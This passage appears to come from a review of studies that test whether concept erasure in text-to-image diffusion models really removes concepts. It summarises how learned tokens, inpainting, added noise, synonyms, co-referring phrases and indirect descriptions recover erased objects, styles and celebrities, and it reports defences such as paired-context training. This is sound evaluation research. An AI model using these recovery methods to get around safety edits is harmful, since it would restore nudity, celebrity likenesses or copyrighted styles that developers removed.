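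The gradient ascent results support the same conclusion. If the token could enable any model to draw a French horn, it should have worked on the gradient ascent model too. The high rates for UCE and ESD-x are therefore good evidence that those models could still draw the objects. They are weaker evidence of how much of each concept remained, because the token may have supplied some of the missing detail.

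#### Starting from part of a picture

Lu and colleagues also tested the models with visual context, using *inpainting*, in which the model fills a hole in an existing picture. The classifier recognised the erased object in 62 to 69 per cent of the completed pictures, compared with 78 per cent for the unedited model, so every erasure method appeared at first to have failed.

The hole, however, covered only about 19 per cent of the picture (225 by 225 pixels out of 512 by 512). The classifier was given the whole picture, so it could often have recognised a garbage truck from its visible cab and wheels. Lu and colleagues therefore also scored the filled area alone, using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The unedited model scored 29.5 and the edited ones between 22.7 and 26.9, so the methods had an effect. Even this score may partly reflect the context, because a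 model can continue the surrounding colours and lines even if it has lost the concept. Filling the same hole with a model trained without the object would be a useful control.

Individual pictures can still be informative. The task vector method had resisted the learned token, but the model edited with that method filled in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

In another test, the unedited model began a picture and the edited model took over after 5 or 10 of the 50 steps. Lu and colleagues also added extra noise after each step, which lets the generation process move further from its usual path. This test used no pictures of the concept and no trained input.

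| Method | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The unfinished picture already contains a rough layout, so we should expect some recovery. But the layout alone can't be enough, because the gradient ascent model almost never turned it into a recognisable object.

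The noise figures in the table need a different adjustment, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 versions for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the target. Two standard ways of generating pictures that include ordinary randomness gave 17 to 18 per cent for UCE without any special technique, not far below the 21.9 per cent with extra noise. A developer who checks an edit with only one generation setting could therefore miss a good deal of what remains of the concept.

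#### Why a method can pass one test and fail another

One test replaces the concept's name with a learned token, another starts the denoising from an unfinished picture, and a third uses noise to change the path the denoising takes.

The learned token recovered 6.3 per cent of the objects that STEREO had erased. The rate rose to 21.2 per cent when the picture was already 10 steps into generation, because STEREO's training had concentrated on text. Against RECE, an automatic search for adversarial prompts recovered 7.2 per cent, but the learned token recovered 58.2 per cent. Even resistance to text inputs can therefore depend on the kind of search.

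Averages can also hide failures. In one example, neither the learned token nor the adversarial search could recover a church erased by gradient ascent or STEREO, but adding noise did. The learned token was the strongest test overall, but no single test found everything the others found.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept. As the edit was strengthened, gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to produce one consistent substitute, while both versions of ESD produced more varied pictures, closer to what the model draws without a prompt. This fits the distinction between removal and avoidance, though they warn that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too. They don't treat the two as strict categories, since STEREO and the task vector method behaved differently across tests.

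The study leaves out actions, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence. It is also unclear what it would mean to erase a style perfectly. Edvard Munch's paintings have something in common with Van Gogh's, and people may disagree about whether erasing one painter's style should affect the other's.

### Tests that need no search

Training a learned token requires access to the model's internals and some computing power. A tester can find out a lot with less effort by asking for the concept in other ordinary words.

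Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased objects such as "cat" and then prompted the models with synonyms or near-synonyms such as "kitten" and "tabby". After erasure with ESD, a classifier recognised the object in 24.5 per cent of pictures when the prompt used the erased name and 50.5 per cent when it used a synonym. The rates were 41.8 and 68.3 per cent for UCE, and 8.1 and 20 per cent for Receler, a method trained against adversarial prompts. The unedited model scored 86.5 and 90.2 per cent, so the synonyms were not much easier before erasure. The gap was wider for artists' styles, where ESD's rate rose from 15.1 to 61.9 per cent.

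The rates for erased names are much higher here than in the study by Lu and colleagues. The prompts were more varied and the classifier was different, so it is more useful to compare a name with its synonyms within each study than to compare rates across the two.

#### From a category to its members

Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably wants cars to disappear as well. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested whether this happens, using 79 everyday objects in 11 categories and six erasure methods. In six categories, members still appeared more than 80 per cent of the time after the category was erased. Adding an adjective could also get around the erasure, since some models that no longer drew a "bird" still drew a "red bird".

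This failure of coverage may also reflect how the model uses category words. People rarely caption a photograph of a car "vehicle", so the link between the two words in the training data may be weak. Saha and colleagues found that erasing several members one after another removed the category more effectively than erasing them all together or erasing only the category's name.

#### Phrases that refer to the same thing

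Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, used a language model to write *co-referring phrases*, which refer to a concept without using its usual name, such as "Disney's iconic mascot" for Mickey Mouse. They covered 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities, and used a vision model to judge whether each picture showed the target. The last column of the table divides ESD-x's rate for the phrases by the unedited model's rate.

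| Target | Unedited: name | Unedited: phrase | ESD-x: name | ESD-x: phrase | Share of phrase rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 91.6% | 3.3% | 39.9% | 44% |
| Characters | 88.3% | 30.1% | 3.3% | 7.7% | 26% |
| Celebrities | 90.9% | 17.9% | 1.8% | 10.8% | 60% |

The unedited model seldom drew a celebrity from a phrase, and 60 per cent of that small ability survived the ESD-x edit. At such low rates, a few mistaken judgements by the vision model could change the share considerably. Still, a tester who hadn't run the phrases on the original model would have wrongly concluded from ESD-x's figures that celebrities and characters are much safer than objects.

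For objects, many of the phrases name a kind of the target, such as "Siamese cat" for "cat", so the 39.9 per cent figure covers both synonyms and narrower terms.

A low rate for phrases can also come from general damage to the model. In the same study, UCE reduced the rate for objects to 8.4 per cent, but it also cut the share of related objects the model drew, which it should have kept, from 80.6 to 14.6 per cent. Amara and colleagues, by contrast, found that UCE preserved 82.7 per cent of similar objects. The same method's results evidently vary widely with its settings, so readers can't judge how well an edit worked from the method's name alone.

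#### Descriptions that leave the target out

*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts, using descriptions that never mention the target. For most concepts, a language model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers selected ones that had made the original generator draw the concept. This at least partly addresses the baseline problem.

Each edited model gets a score from 0 to 1. A picture scores zero if two separate checks both find the erased concept in it. Otherwise, the more closely it resembles the original model's picture, the higher it scores. A model therefore scores well if it removes Van Gogh's style but keeps the tree and the night sky.

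For artists' styles, all eleven methods scored at least 0.93 on a similar measure when the prompt named the artist. When the prompt used a description instead, ten of them scored between 0.18 and 0.42. The eleventh scored 0.58 but badly damaged the model's other pictures. In one edited model, asking for a painting of a starry night brought back Van Gogh's style.

Celebrities and copyrighted content were harder to bring back after erasure. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that descriptions of characters produce varied pictures that don't always match the target, which fits the low rates for Xue's unedited model. A style may be easier to bring back because the subjects an artist often painted suggest it, so the prompt doesn't have to describe a face precisely enough to make it recognisable.

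### Erasing across many contexts

If erasing a concept by one name leaves other phrases that still produce it, a developer can train on those phrases too. Xue and colleagues added phrases that refer to the same concept to the set to erase, and similar but distinct concepts to the set to keep. On objects, their method reduced recognition to 1.3 per cent for the name, 12.8 per cent for phrases used in training and 26.3 per cent for new phrases. It also kept 79.6 per cent of the related objects, compared with 69.9 per cent for ESD-x. The improvement extended to new phrases, but recognition was about twice as high for them as for the training phrases.

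Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlearn in Context* that a single embedding describes a concept poorly, because nearby embeddings can produce it too. When they mixed a moderate amount of noise into the embedding of a prompt for a church, a classifier still included "church" in its top five guesses for 91 per cent of the unedited generator's images.

The method uses pairs of prompts with the same context. For example, it trains the edited model to respond to "Henry Cavill waving" as the original model would respond to a neutral subject waving. Because both prompts include waving, only the person is left to change. Paired training for probes follows the same logic.

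An experiment with five objects shows why the pairing matters. It compared ordinary ESD with a version trained on more varied prompts and a version that used pairs.

| Training | Erased objects absent | Other objects preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ESD | 89.1% | 47.0% |
| More varied prompts, no pairing | 98.7% | 35.0% |
| Paired contexts | 95.4% | 73.0% |

Adding prompts without pairs erased more of the targets but also more of everything else, presumably because the model learned to forget the contexts too. Adding prompts with pairs still erased most of the targets and preserved far more of the other objects.

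The researchers then erased ten celebrities from a generator and applied the added-noise test of Lu and colleagues. A vision model rated how closely the pictures resembled the erased people, on a scale from 0 to 100. With an existing method called AP, the average rating was 39.6 after ordinary erasure and 14.9 after erasure with paired contexts. These ratings measure resemblance, not the percentage of pictures that showed a recognisable celebrity. The benefit was smaller with another method, AGE, where the rating fell only from about 33 to 30.

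For the video game character Mario, the team also used descriptions that left out his name. Resemblance fell from 8.1 to 3.8, but it was already low. Paired training only modestly reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts for nudity, from 46–54 per cent to 39–41 per cent.

Pham, Truong and colleagues suggest that their method removes concepts instead of merely avoiding them. The results fit that idea but don't establish it, because covering more contexts could also make avoidance broader. Their three main recovery tests didn't include a learned token, which recovered the most in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. If a learned token brought the celebrities back as easily as it brought back UCE's objects, the method would be a better form of avoidance. Such avoidance might still be enough for a company that runs the generator and accepts only text from customers, but not for a developer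 who publishes the weights.

Other researchers now use pictures to help specify what to erase. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) combines text with images because text-only methods stay tied to the prompts used during erasure. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many existing methods as redirecting the model's response to text related to the target. Pictures can capture details that a name leaves out, but they also show things that aren't part of the target. If every reference photograph of an actor shows him in a suit, the edit may affect suits as well, so a developer should test it on pictures of other people in suits and of the actor in other clothes.
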